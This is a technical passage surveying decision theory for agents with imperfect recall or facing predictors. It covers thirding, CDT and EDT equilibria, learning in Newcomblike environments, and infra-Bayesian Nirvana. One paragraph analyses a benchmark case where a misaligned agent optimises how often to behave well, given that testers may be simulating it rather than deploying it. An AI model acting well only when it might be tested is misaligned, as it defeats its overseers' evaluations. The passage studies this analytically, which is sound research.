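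P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σₛ′ E[#(s′) | π]

The probability is thus the expected number of visits to s divided by the expected number of visits to all the points the agent might be at. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she remembers no earlier waking. On average, one in three wakings follows heads, so a thirder who wakes gives heads a probability of 1/3. A rival rule, which *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls generalised double halving, gives 1/2. A halver keeps the original probability of each course of events and divides it equally among the wakings it contains.

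The choice between these rules affects what a causal agent does. At p = 2/3, halving gives the driver a probability of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. His expected payoff is then 5/3 for continuing and 4/3 for turning off, so he abandons his plan. A causal driver with halving beliefs settles on continuing with probability of about 0.74, which scores slightly less than the best policy.

Thirding also has an odd consequence, since it raises the value the driver puts on his trip from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 when he reaches an exit. As Grove and Halpern pointed out in the same debate, he would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the trip before he sets out, but would refuse it at an exit. With halving beliefs, the value stays at 4/3. Which rule is better therefore depends partly on whether the beliefs are meant to keep the plan stable or to keep its expected value the same.

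Thirding keeps the plan stable because it turns the causal calculation into a calculation about small changes to the policy. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability p. At the first exit, continuing pays 4 − 3p more than turning off, because he still expects to continue with probability p at the second. At the second exit, continuing pays 3 less. He expects one visit to the first exit and p visits to the second, so his expected gain from continuing is

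[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the derivative of V(p), the rate at which the score calculated in the bar changes with p. The denominator is the expected number of visits, which is always positive, so a causal driver at an exit wants to raise p exactly when a slight increase would have improved the plan.

The same relation holds whenever the outcome depends on the policy only through the actions of exact copies. A small change in the policy alters the action at every point in the information set, but the extra effect of altering two actions together is proportional to the square of the change. If the change is small enough, the agent can ignore this extra effect and add up the effects of altering one action at a time. CDT computes those effects, and thirding weights each one by how often it occurs. No small change to an ex ante optimal policy raises the score,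 so a causal agent following one never finds a better action, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved.

### Policies that pass the test without being the best

The theorem shows that CDT with thirding beliefs is compatible with the best policy, meaning that an agent that already expects to follow that policy will not want to depart from it. The same may be true of other policies, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will end up with.

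Tewolde and colleagues give an example with a longer motorway that has three identical-looking exits. Turning off at the third is worth 6, and every other outcome is worth 0. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which scores about 0.89. But a driver who expects always to turn off must be at the first exit. If he continued, he would turn off at the second and still get 0. He therefore has no reason to change under CDT, so always turning off passes the test with a score of 0.

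A policy is a *CDT equilibrium* if it passes the causal test at every information set. It is an *EDT equilibrium* if the agent also cannot gain by changing its rule at one information set and following the new rule on every visit. Always turning off fails this stricter test, because continuing half the time at every exit would score 0.75. With a single player and a single information set, the EDT equilibria are exactly the best policies.

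With several information sets, a bad policy can pass even the evidential test. For example, suppose a player chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. Choosing right twice gives a payoff of 2, choosing left twice gives 1, and any other combination gives 0. An agent that expects to choose left twice would do worse by changing only one choice. Increasing the payoff for choosing right twice can make this equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best policy. To find the better policy, the agent must consider changing both choices together, as UDT1.1 does.

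### Recasting a predictor as a simulation

These results assume exact copies, but a predictor may resemble the agent only loosely. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far the approach extends. They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. Before the agent observes anything, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

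They suppose that the predictor works as follows:

1. It tosses a coin.
2. On heads, it fills or leaves empty the opaque box at random.
3. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

The predictor is right half the time on heads and always on tails, which gives 75% overall. The agent might now be in one of three situations: the real choice after heads, the real choice after tails, or the simulation after tails. Each occurs in half of all runs on average, so thirding gives each a probability of 1/3. If the agent is in the simulation, taking one box causes the real agent to receive another $1,000,000. If it is making the real choice, taking one box costs $1,000. A causal agent that cares about what the real agent receives therefore expects to gain about $332,667 by one-boxing.

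A halver would put the probability of being simulated at 1/4 and would also take one box, with an expected gain of $249,250. The rules disagree when the predictor is barely better than chance. Ex ante evaluation and CDT with thirding both favour one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, as EDT does. CDT with halving favours it only above about 50.1%.

Unlike an FDT agent, this agent controls either the real action or the prediction, but not both, and doesn't know which. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nothing simulates the agent in the ordinary sense, because whatever acts exactly as the agent does should count as a copy. This goes well beyond treating simulations as copies, since someone can accept that a detailed simulation might have experiences like their own and still be sure that they are not an entry in a predictor's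 table.

Their harder example involves the twins Dorothea and Theodora in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memories, makes her choice twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only she does, 5 if only Theodora does, and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks that Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

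F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea's probability of being simulated is then 6/7, because there are six simulations and one real choice.

Three policies now pass the causal test. Their ex ante scores follow from the payoffs, which give 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p):

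| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best available and the second is the worst. The second passes because a small change in p makes no difference to the score at either the bottom or the top of a curve. All three policies are consistent with Dorothea's beliefs and CDT, so something else must lead her to the best one.

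### When simulations can stand in for dependence

Cooper and colleagues call anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy a *dependant*, and the function from the agent's policy to the dependant's policy a *dependence function*. They prove that a finite number of sampled actions can reproduce a dependence function exactly if and only if the function can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients.

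This excludes some simple cases. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), so it never cooperates if the agent is certain to defect and always cooperates if the agent is equally likely to do either. A simulator that saw only defections would have to defect, because the agent might be certain to defect. But any finite sample from an agent that cooperates half the time may contain only defections, so the simulator would sometimes defect against that agent too. A predictor that read the probability directly from the agent's code would not have this problem. However, when Cooper and colleagues let the agent treat itself as such a predictor by using the dependence function directly, the result was not compatible with the best policy.

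Increasing the number of samples can bring the approximation as close as desired to any continuous dependence function. Some sequence of policies that pass the causal test in the approximate problems will then approach the set of best policies in the original problem. If the approximations are odd enough, such sequences can also converge to policies outside that set.

The more general rule, *generalised generalised thirding*, doesn't require simulations. It applies if the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning that a small change in the agent's policy has an effect with a well-defined rate. The agent gives each dependant a weight and multiplies it by how often that dependant is expected to act. These products determine the probability the agent assigns to being each dependant. The rule also specifies how the agent's action would translate into a change in the dependant's behaviour.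 Together, the weight and the translation must reproduce the effect of a small change in the agent's policy.

Cooper and colleagues apply this to a second version of the twins' problem, in which a drug makes Dorothea choose at random 20% of the time. The probability that Theodora cooperates in both of her choices equals the probability that the drugged Dorothea cooperates. The dependence function contains a square root, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it. They give Dorothea's own choice a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's two choices a weight of 2. Dorothea then thinks she is herself with probability 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 and Theodora with probability 5/6. Cooperating loses 2 if she is herself and gains an average of 0.6 if she is Theodora, so its expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. She therefore always cooperates, which is also the ex ante optimal policy.

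Cooper and colleagues prove that a policy passes the causal test under this rule exactly when no small change would raise its ex ante score. The best policy therefore always passes, provided that the dependence functions are differentiable and that, once the policies are fixed, the choices at different times are independent of each other. They also show that the result can fail without the second condition.

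A more basic obstacle arises when the dependence function is discontinuous, as it would be for a predictor that treated certainty differently from a 99.999% probability. For some problems with such functions, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest requirements makes the best policy pass. First, the theory must give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and the agent's action must make that copy more likely to take the same action. Second, the theory must give no probability to situations that cannot occur.

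The theorem lets a causal agent accept the best policy, but the beliefs it requires are hard to justify on other grounds. Many different weights satisfy the rule, so the problem doesn't fix how likely Dorothea is to be Theodora. The rule may also require an agent to think it could be someone whose observations differ from its own. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see from her shoes which one she is. Cooper and colleagues still allow her to assign some probability to being the other twin, because otherwise a causal agent might still defect.

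A causal theorist may also reject the standard that these beliefs are designed to meet. Cooper and colleagues compute the ex ante score by conditioning on the policy, which includes any dependence between the policy and the rest of the world, causal or not. If a predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth, this score would favour one-boxing, but a causal agent planning later in life would still favour two-boxing, as in retro blackmail. The theorem reconciles causal choice with evidential planning, but it gives no reason to prefer evidential planning to causal planning.

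### Scoring from the start or from the current instance

Tewolde and colleagues argue that an agent with imperfect recall should judge each choice by its effect on the agent's ex ante score. The alternative is the *de se* standpoint, from which the agent judges each choice by what it can expect from its current situation onwards.

Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the difference between the de se and ex ante standpoints with a player who remembers everything. The player plans to go left with a tiny probability ε at the first step and, if that happens, to go right at the second step for a payoff of 0. Going left again would give a payoff of 1. Once at the second step, the player would gain 1 by changing the plan, but the change would raise the ex ante score by only ε because the player so rarely gets there. Tewolde and colleagues think the de se standpoint may suit people, who care about what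 happens to their current selves. They argue that the overall result is what matters for an AI agent or a team.

They also give a technical reason, which is that evaluating a choice de se requires beliefs about where the agent is within the information set. If the agent's policy never reaches that set, thirding divides zero by zero, and a further rule is needed to supply the beliefs. Ex ante evaluation doesn't need them in this case, because a causal change at a set the policy never reaches has no effect on the score.

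When the agent reaches the information set, the two measures differ only by a positive factor, as in the earlier derivation of when the two levels agree, so they favour the same actions. The argument supports using the ex ante standpoint to decide which mistakes are worth correcting, but it does not settle whether a change of mind at one exit should count as a change at both.

### How hard the best policy is to find

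Under imperfect recall, a policy's score is a polynomial in its action probabilities, as V(p) is for the driver. Conversely, one can turn any problem of maximising a polynomial over such probabilities into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard, in general, as maximising such a polynomial, even for one player who knows every rule of the game.

Tewolde and colleagues combine earlier results with their own. For one player, they report:

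| Task | Moderate precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a target score | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an EDT equilibrium | Polynomial time if the number of actions per information set is bounded | PLS-complete under the same condition |
| Find a CDT equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. The classes PLS and CLS contain search problems in which repeated local improvements eventually reach a solution but may take an enormous number of steps. Researchers believe CLS is the smaller and easier class.

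A causal test is easier partly because the agent can check one action at a time, without considering mixtures. To check an EDT equilibrium, the agent must maximise a polynomial, because changing the rule affects every visit at once.

A game with several players may have no stable solution. In one example, a footballer decides which way to shoot before the whistle, forgets her choice, and has to decide again before kicking. She can score only if the two decisions match, and a goalkeeper tries to guess the direction. If she is predictable, the goalkeeper can stop her, but if she randomises at each step, her decisions may not match. The game has no Nash equilibrium in which she randomises separately at each step. Deciding whether a game has such an equilibrium, or an EDT equilibrium, is harder in general than any NP-complete problem, on standard assumptions. A CDT equilibrium always exists,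 and finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It may make causal reasoning more practical, but a CDT equilibrium is easier to find because it only has to meet a weaker condition. The driver's policy of always turning off, for example, is a CDT equilibrium.

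### Algorithms on larger problems

Local methods may still find good policies in practice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first benchmark for such problems and used it to generate 61 test cases of three types. In the first, testers may run an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell simulation from deployment. In the second, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but must forget unsuitable ones for privacy reasons. The third type is randomly generated decision trees.

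A small case of the first type shows what the methods have to deal with. A misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly in deployment and 1 for acting well. Testers simulate it with probability 4/5, and if it behaves well they may simulate it once more with the same probability. Acting badly in a simulation ends the process with a payoff of 0. If g is its probability of acting well, its score is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

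The best policy for the agent is g ≈ 0.55, which scores about 2.43, compared with 1 for always acting well and 2 for always acting badly. Always acting badly is also a CDT equilibrium. If an agent with that policy acted well once, it would on average lose 1.8 through the chance that it is already deployed and gain only 1.6 through the chance that it is in a simulation. Simulation gives even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well about half the time, but an agent that improves its policy in small steps from the wrong starting point may never find that policy.

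The study compared Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum, with seven methods that look for CDT equilibria. Three were forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that improves the score fastest. The other four were forms of *regret matching*, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current mixture and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. Regret matching needs no tuning, but the researchers used the best of several settings for each gradient method. They ran each of the seven methods from 12 random starting points and used the median result. Most runs had a limit of four hours.

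| Method | Runs to completion | Matches the best score found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive gradient method | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with about 4 million nodes, regret matching+ reached the same score as gradient descent in 7 minutes instead of 45. The advantage of regret matching was clearer in its scores than in its reliability, since AMSGrad finished more often than any form of regret matching. Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues have since proved that a version of regret matching+ converges to an approximate CDT equilibrium, while the original method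 can take exponentially long.

In Tewolde and colleagues' detailed results, the local methods found the best policy on the smaller problems, where Gurobi finished and so established what it was. On three random problems with 24,000 to 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a better policy than the median run of any local method listed. On the smallest of the three, Gurobi's policy scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the local methods. The researchers also constructed a problem on which their gradient descent and regret matching methods all converge to a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

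## Environments that respond to the policy itself

An agent can treat a predictor as a copy only if it knows how its policy affects the predictor, and often it has only a rough idea. For example, it may know that people behave differently around it once they learn what it tends to do. It can then leave copies and predictors out of its model and let the environment depend directly on its policy. Such an environment is *policy-dependent*, because its behaviour depends on the whole policy as well as on the actions the agent actually takes.

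*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of an experiment in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The experiment would probably favour careful driving, because fewer accidents make up for longer journeys. But if a company sold many cars that always drove carefully, people would learn this and start cutting them off. Journeys would take even longer, and some of the safety benefit would disappear. The company needs to know the effect of always driving carefully, which the experiment doesn't measure because it only compares individual days.

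### Newcomblike decision processes

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues add the policy to both rules and call the result a *Newcomblike decision process*. It consists of

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions
- a transition rule T(s, a, π), which gives the probabilities of the next state
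- a reward rule R(s, a, s′, π), which gives a bounded and possibly random reward for moving from s to s′
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

In a Markov decision process, a policy gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. The transition and reward functions are also defined for actions the policy never takes, so one can ask what would happen if the agent took one of them.

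Bell and colleagues mostly assume that the rules are continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy has a small effect on what happens. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. They think the assumption is often realistic, because a predictor with the agent's source code can estimate the action probabilities by running the code many times, even if it can't work them out exactly.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. For a given p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The score of the whole policy is

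V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so the best policy is always to take one box, which scores 10.

This predictor forecasts the agent's probabilities rather than its particular act. In the more usual version, the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The reward then depends only on the act, so an ordinary Markov decision process is enough. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing would earn 9 on average and two-boxing 6, so an agent that tried both would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone with its source code may be able to predict its probabilities.

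### Learning to take both boxes

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and revises its estimates according to the rewards it gets. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected reward from taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π and it follows π afterwards. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it ever takes has the highest value of q_π in that state:

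π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)

The name comes from a philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that decision. The test varies the act while holding fixed the policy and everything in the environment that responds to it. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it takes are equally good by this measure, even if an action it never takes would be better.

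Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on, and that the probability of choosing an action with nearly the highest estimate approaches 1. If some other action were better under that policy, its estimate would eventually be higher, and the learner would change its behaviour. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition in continuous problems if the learner never stops exploring and adjusts its estimates at suitable rates.

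In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes:

| Probability of taking one box | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts in the first row finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it takes both more often. The same is true in every other row, so it continues until it always takes both boxes and earns 5, half of what the best policy earns. Its estimates are correct throughout, but it compares actions taken under the same policy. Moving to a worse policy lowers the rewards of both actions equally, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

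A learner that always takes one box and never explores could keep the best policy. Bell and colleagues prove that when a learner stops trying some actions, convergence requires only that the policy be weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy meets this condition because it takes only one action in each state. But this learner takes one box only because it hasn't found out that taking both pays more. Exploration, which normally keeps a learner from settling on a bad policy, would lead this one away from the best policy.

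A causal agent in the previous section could reach one-boxing by considering that it might be the predictor's simulation. The value-based learner has no comparable way to account for the prediction. It credits a reward only to the action it has just taken, even though its policy also influenced the reward through the prediction.

Alternatively, the learner can assign values to policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those considered. They also mention newer methods that learn to predict the expected reward of any given policy. These methods would avoid the problem in principle, but it is not yet clear how practical they are.

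### When learners settle on good policies, or on none

Some ratifiable policies are also optimal. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't, and Death can predict the agent's probabilities but not the outcome of its randomisation. If the agent stays with probability p, its score is 20p(1 − p). The best policy, staying half the time, scores 5 and is the only strongly ratifiable policy.

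When there are several ratifiable policies, a learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent and its copy each choose a or b, randomising independently. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. There are three strongly ratifiable policies: always choosing a, which scores 2; always choosing b, which scores 1; and choosing a with probability 1/3, which scores 2/3. In symmetric games against a player with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them.

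Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward all but a small, shrinking fraction of the time. In Death in Damascus, it always strongly favours one city, so it can't converge to an even mixture. Death will probably be in whichever city it favours, so its expected reward is always close to 0.

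A *softmax* learner chooses actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with its estimates of their value, and over time it favors the action with the highest estimate more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested such a learner on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if its preference for the highest estimate strengthened slowly enough.

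Softmax learners can also fail. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each with probability 1/3. A learner tends to drift away from this policy when it gets close, and they prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles on any policy. They suspect that something similar happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. In their experiments, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the three moves in longer and longer cycles, but they have no proof that this continues forever.

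The model is broader than standard game theory because the environment can respond to the policy in any way. Other drivers, for example, need not maximise expected utility, and may act on a crude idea of how a self-driving car behaves. But someone has to specify the responses or the agent has to learn them, and a learner that assigns values only to individual actions cannot represent them.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

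Kosoy and Appel's physicalist theory builds on their earlier *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents that cannot fully describe their environment. Kosoy explained the motivation on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for everything that might happen. Like the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it needs a grain of truth. But the agent has to do calculations with every hypothesis on its list, which makes it more complex than any of them, so the list can't include an exact description of the agent or of anything that simulates it. Kosoy therefore regards problems with predictors as a special case of acting well in a world too complex to model.

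Her solution is to let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. In the simplest case, with only two possible outcomes, a hypothesis might be that the probability of one of them is between 0.3 and 0.45. Or an agent might believe that every second bit in an endless sequence is 0 and have no opinion about the rest. Its hypothesis would then be the set of all distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. The agent can give prior probabilities to different sets, but not to the distributions within a set. Uncertainty that the agent doesn't express as probabilities is called *Knightian*.

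The agent scores each policy by its worst expected utility across the distributions in the set. Suppose the agent with the umbrella knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. Carrying the umbrella scores 6 whatever the probability of rain. Leaving it at home scores 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 in the worst case, so the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian agent that considered every probability in the range equally likely would leave it at home, because the expected utility of doing so is 6.25.

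The possible distributions may depend on the policy, so the theory uses a *belief function* Θ, which assigns a set of distributions over histories to each policy. The score is

V(π) = min over μ in Θ(π) of Σₕ μ(h) U(h)

If Θ(π) contains only the distribution P(h | π), this is the ordinary score of a policy. An agent that knew exactly how its environment responds to each policy would therefore make the same choices as under policy selection. An agent with several candidate environments and no probabilities for them would choose the policy with the highest worst-case score across them. Kosoy and Appel prove that belief functions can represent such problems, as long as changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now.

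So far, the agent's beliefs still depend on the policy, because Θ takes the policy as an input. The agent might not need this dependence if it could get the same scores from a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to what it actually does.

### Newcomb's problem with Nirvana

Kosoy and Appel's method for this uses an imaginary observation called *Nirvana*, which ends the history and is worth infinite reward:

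1. For each policy the agent might have, write down an environment that behaves as if the agent had that policy.
2. In each of these environments, let any action that contradicts the assumed policy lead to Nirvana.
3. Put all the environments in one set, and score each of the agent's policies by its worst result in the set.

Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor needs two environments, one for each prediction:

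| | Environment that assumes one-boxing | Environment that assumes two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, the worst case for taking one box would be an empty box, worth $0, while taking both would be worth at least $1,000, so the agent would take both. With Nirvana, a wrong prediction leads to an infinitely good outcome, which is never the worst case, so only correct predictions can determine the worst case. The agent doesn't expect to reach Nirvana, and its actual environment need not offer that reward.

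The method also works for predictors that make mistakes. If the predictor is wrong 10% of the time, the environment that assumes one-boxing fills the box with probability 0.9. An agent that takes one box goes to Nirvana only if the environment assumed two-boxing, not whenever the box is empty. One-boxing then scores $900,000 and two-boxing scores $101,000, the same as under EDT.

Newcomb's problem can be simplified further by replacing the environments with a set of two histories. In one, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and in the other it takes both and gets $1,000. To score a policy, the agent assigns the best possible utility to any history the policy could not produce, then takes the lowest utility in the set. This gives the same two scores, although the set is defined without reference to a policy or a predictor. Appel later showed that Nirvana arises naturally from this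 way of scoring, which makes Nirvana look less like a trick.

This works only if the agent's beliefs about its own choice are a set of distributions. In a variant of the earlier cosmic-ray example, going left is worth 0.4 and going right is worth 0.5, but either is worth 0 if a ray has reversed the agent's decision. Suppose the agent has a single distribution, in which it goes left with probability 0.999 and goes right only because of a cosmic ray, and that any history its policy contradicts counts as 1, the highest possible utility. Going left then scores 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, while going right scores 0.999, all of it from contradicting the agent's own forecast. Going right is correct here, but by the same reasoning an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't.

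The agent can avoid this by not assigning a probability to its own decision. It keeps two distributions, one in which it decides to go left and one in which it decides to go right, each with a 0.001 chance that a cosmic ray reverses the decision. Going left still scores 0.4006. The worst case for going right is now 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005, which comes from the second distribution. The agent goes right because that is the better option, and contradicted histories contribute very little.

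### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Appel divide belief functions into three classes according to how the policy can affect what happens. The definitions below are for sets of probability distributions, though the full definitions also allow more general objects.

- **Causal:** for every distribution μ in Θ(π), there is an ordinary environment in which π produces μ and every other policy π′ produces some distribution in Θ(π′). The belief function is what one gets by letting each policy act in the same set of environments, which may contain Nirvana.
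- **Pseudocausal:** no history contains Nirvana, and if μ is in Θ(π) and π′ could also produce every history to which μ gives positive probability, then μ is in Θ(π′).
- **Acausal:** no history contains Nirvana, and there is no further condition on how the sets for different policies are related.

All three classes must also meet some general conditions, one of which limits the influence of the distant future. In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, this condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It excludes a predictor that requires the agent to take one box in every round forever, because a change to the policy in an extremely remote round would then affect the box today. Kosoy and Appel use this condition to prove that a best policy exists.

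Pseudocausality is roughly a fairness condition. It requires that if μ is possible for an agent with one policy, it is also possible for an agent with any other policy that differs only in histories with probability zero under μ. The environment can respond to what the agent would do in a situation only if the agent has some chance of reaching that situation and showing that the prediction was wrong. This is stricter than the fairness condition in the first section, which lets payoffs depend on anything the agent would do.

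Pseudocausal problems are also the ones in which beliefs about histories can replace beliefs about how the world responds to policies. The agent's choice then matters only because its actions rule out some histories. Adding Nirvana converts any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and removing Nirvana recovers the original.

### Transparent boxes and the chance of error

Kosoy and Appel classify Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, evidential blackmail and counterfactual mugging as pseudocausal. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay can contradict a prediction that it would refuse, because there is a 50% chance that it will be asked.

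When the predictor in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is perfect, the belief function is acausal because it violates pseudocausality. One agent takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty, while a second agent always takes both. The first agent finds the large box full, and the second finds it empty and leaves with $1,000. But the first agent would also take both boxes if the large one were empty, so its policy is consistent with the second agent's history. Pseudocausality therefore requires that history to be possible for the first agent too, and the problem as stated doesn't allow it.

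Nirvana doesn't help here. Suppose the environment is built on the false assumption that the first agent always takes both boxes. It leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both, as assumed. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the assumption. Its worst case is then $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both, and the two policies tie for best.

The problem becomes pseudocausal if the predictor has any chance of error. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. In the environment built on the assumption that the agent always takes both boxes, the large box will still be full 1% of the time. The first agent would then take one box, contradict the assumption and reach Nirvana. A 1% chance of an infinite reward is infinitely good, so this environment is no longer the worst case, and the policy gets its correct score of $990,010.

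A finite reward B may be too small. The first agent would expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01B in the environment that misjudges it, so B has to be at least about $98.9 million, nearly 100 times the prize in the large box, to keep that environment from being the worst case. A predictor that made fewer mistakes would require a still larger reward. With a finite B, the Nirvana method is sure to give the correct scores only if the agent has a good chance of contradicting any wrong prediction that has a large effect.

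Kosoy and Appel offer two solutions for a perfect predictor. The agent can use the acausal belief function directly instead of describing the problem as a set of environments. Alternatively, the theory can treat some events as possible even though their probability is smaller than any positive number, and exclude from the worst case any environment in which Nirvana is possible in this sense.

Some problems with a perfect predictor don't have this difficulty. In the earlier counterfactual blackmail case, the researcher releases a virus only if the agent would pay. If the environment wrongly treats a refusing agent as one that would pay, the agent receives the threat, refuses, and so reaches Nirvana. Its worst case is therefore that it never receives a threat. The difficulty generally arises when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to bring that situation about, because a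 false prediction then keeps the agent out of it. It doesn't arise when the agent accepts a greater loss in a bad situation to prevent that situation.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism gives a completely formal solution to a very large class of these problems, and that updateless decision theory had previously lacked a full mathematical definition. The results support the claim of a formal solution for problems whose structure the agent already knows. The task is harder if the agent must first discover that something is predicting it, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their analysis of these examples assumes the agent starts with the right hypothesis.

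### Updating without abandoning the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent can update on its observations and still carry out the policy it would have chosen in advance. Kosoy explained that updating every distribution in a set by the usual rule doesn't achieve this. The theory therefore pairs each distribution with a number b. When the agent observes something, it keeps the part of the distribution that agrees with the observation, without rescaling it, and adds the expected utility of the part that was ruled out to b.

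Suppose the agent in the transparent boxes problem sees that the large box is full, and the chance of error is 1%. If its policy is to take one box when the large box is full and both when it is empty, the large box had a 0.99 probability of being full, and the empty case contributes 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 to b. The policy scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $10 = $990,010. If its policy is always to take both, the large box had a 0.01 probability of being full, and the empty case contributes 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 to b. This policy scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + $990 = $11,000. The first policy scores higher, so the agent takes one box even though it can see that the large box is full.

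These are the scores the two policies had before any observation. Ordinary updating would rescale both probabilities to 1 and discard b, and taking both boxes would then look better by $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering how likely each policy made the observation and what that policy would have done elsewhere. Kosoy and Appel prove that judgements before and after an update always agree in this way, but note that real agents don't know their entire policy for situations that never arose.

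### An implementation

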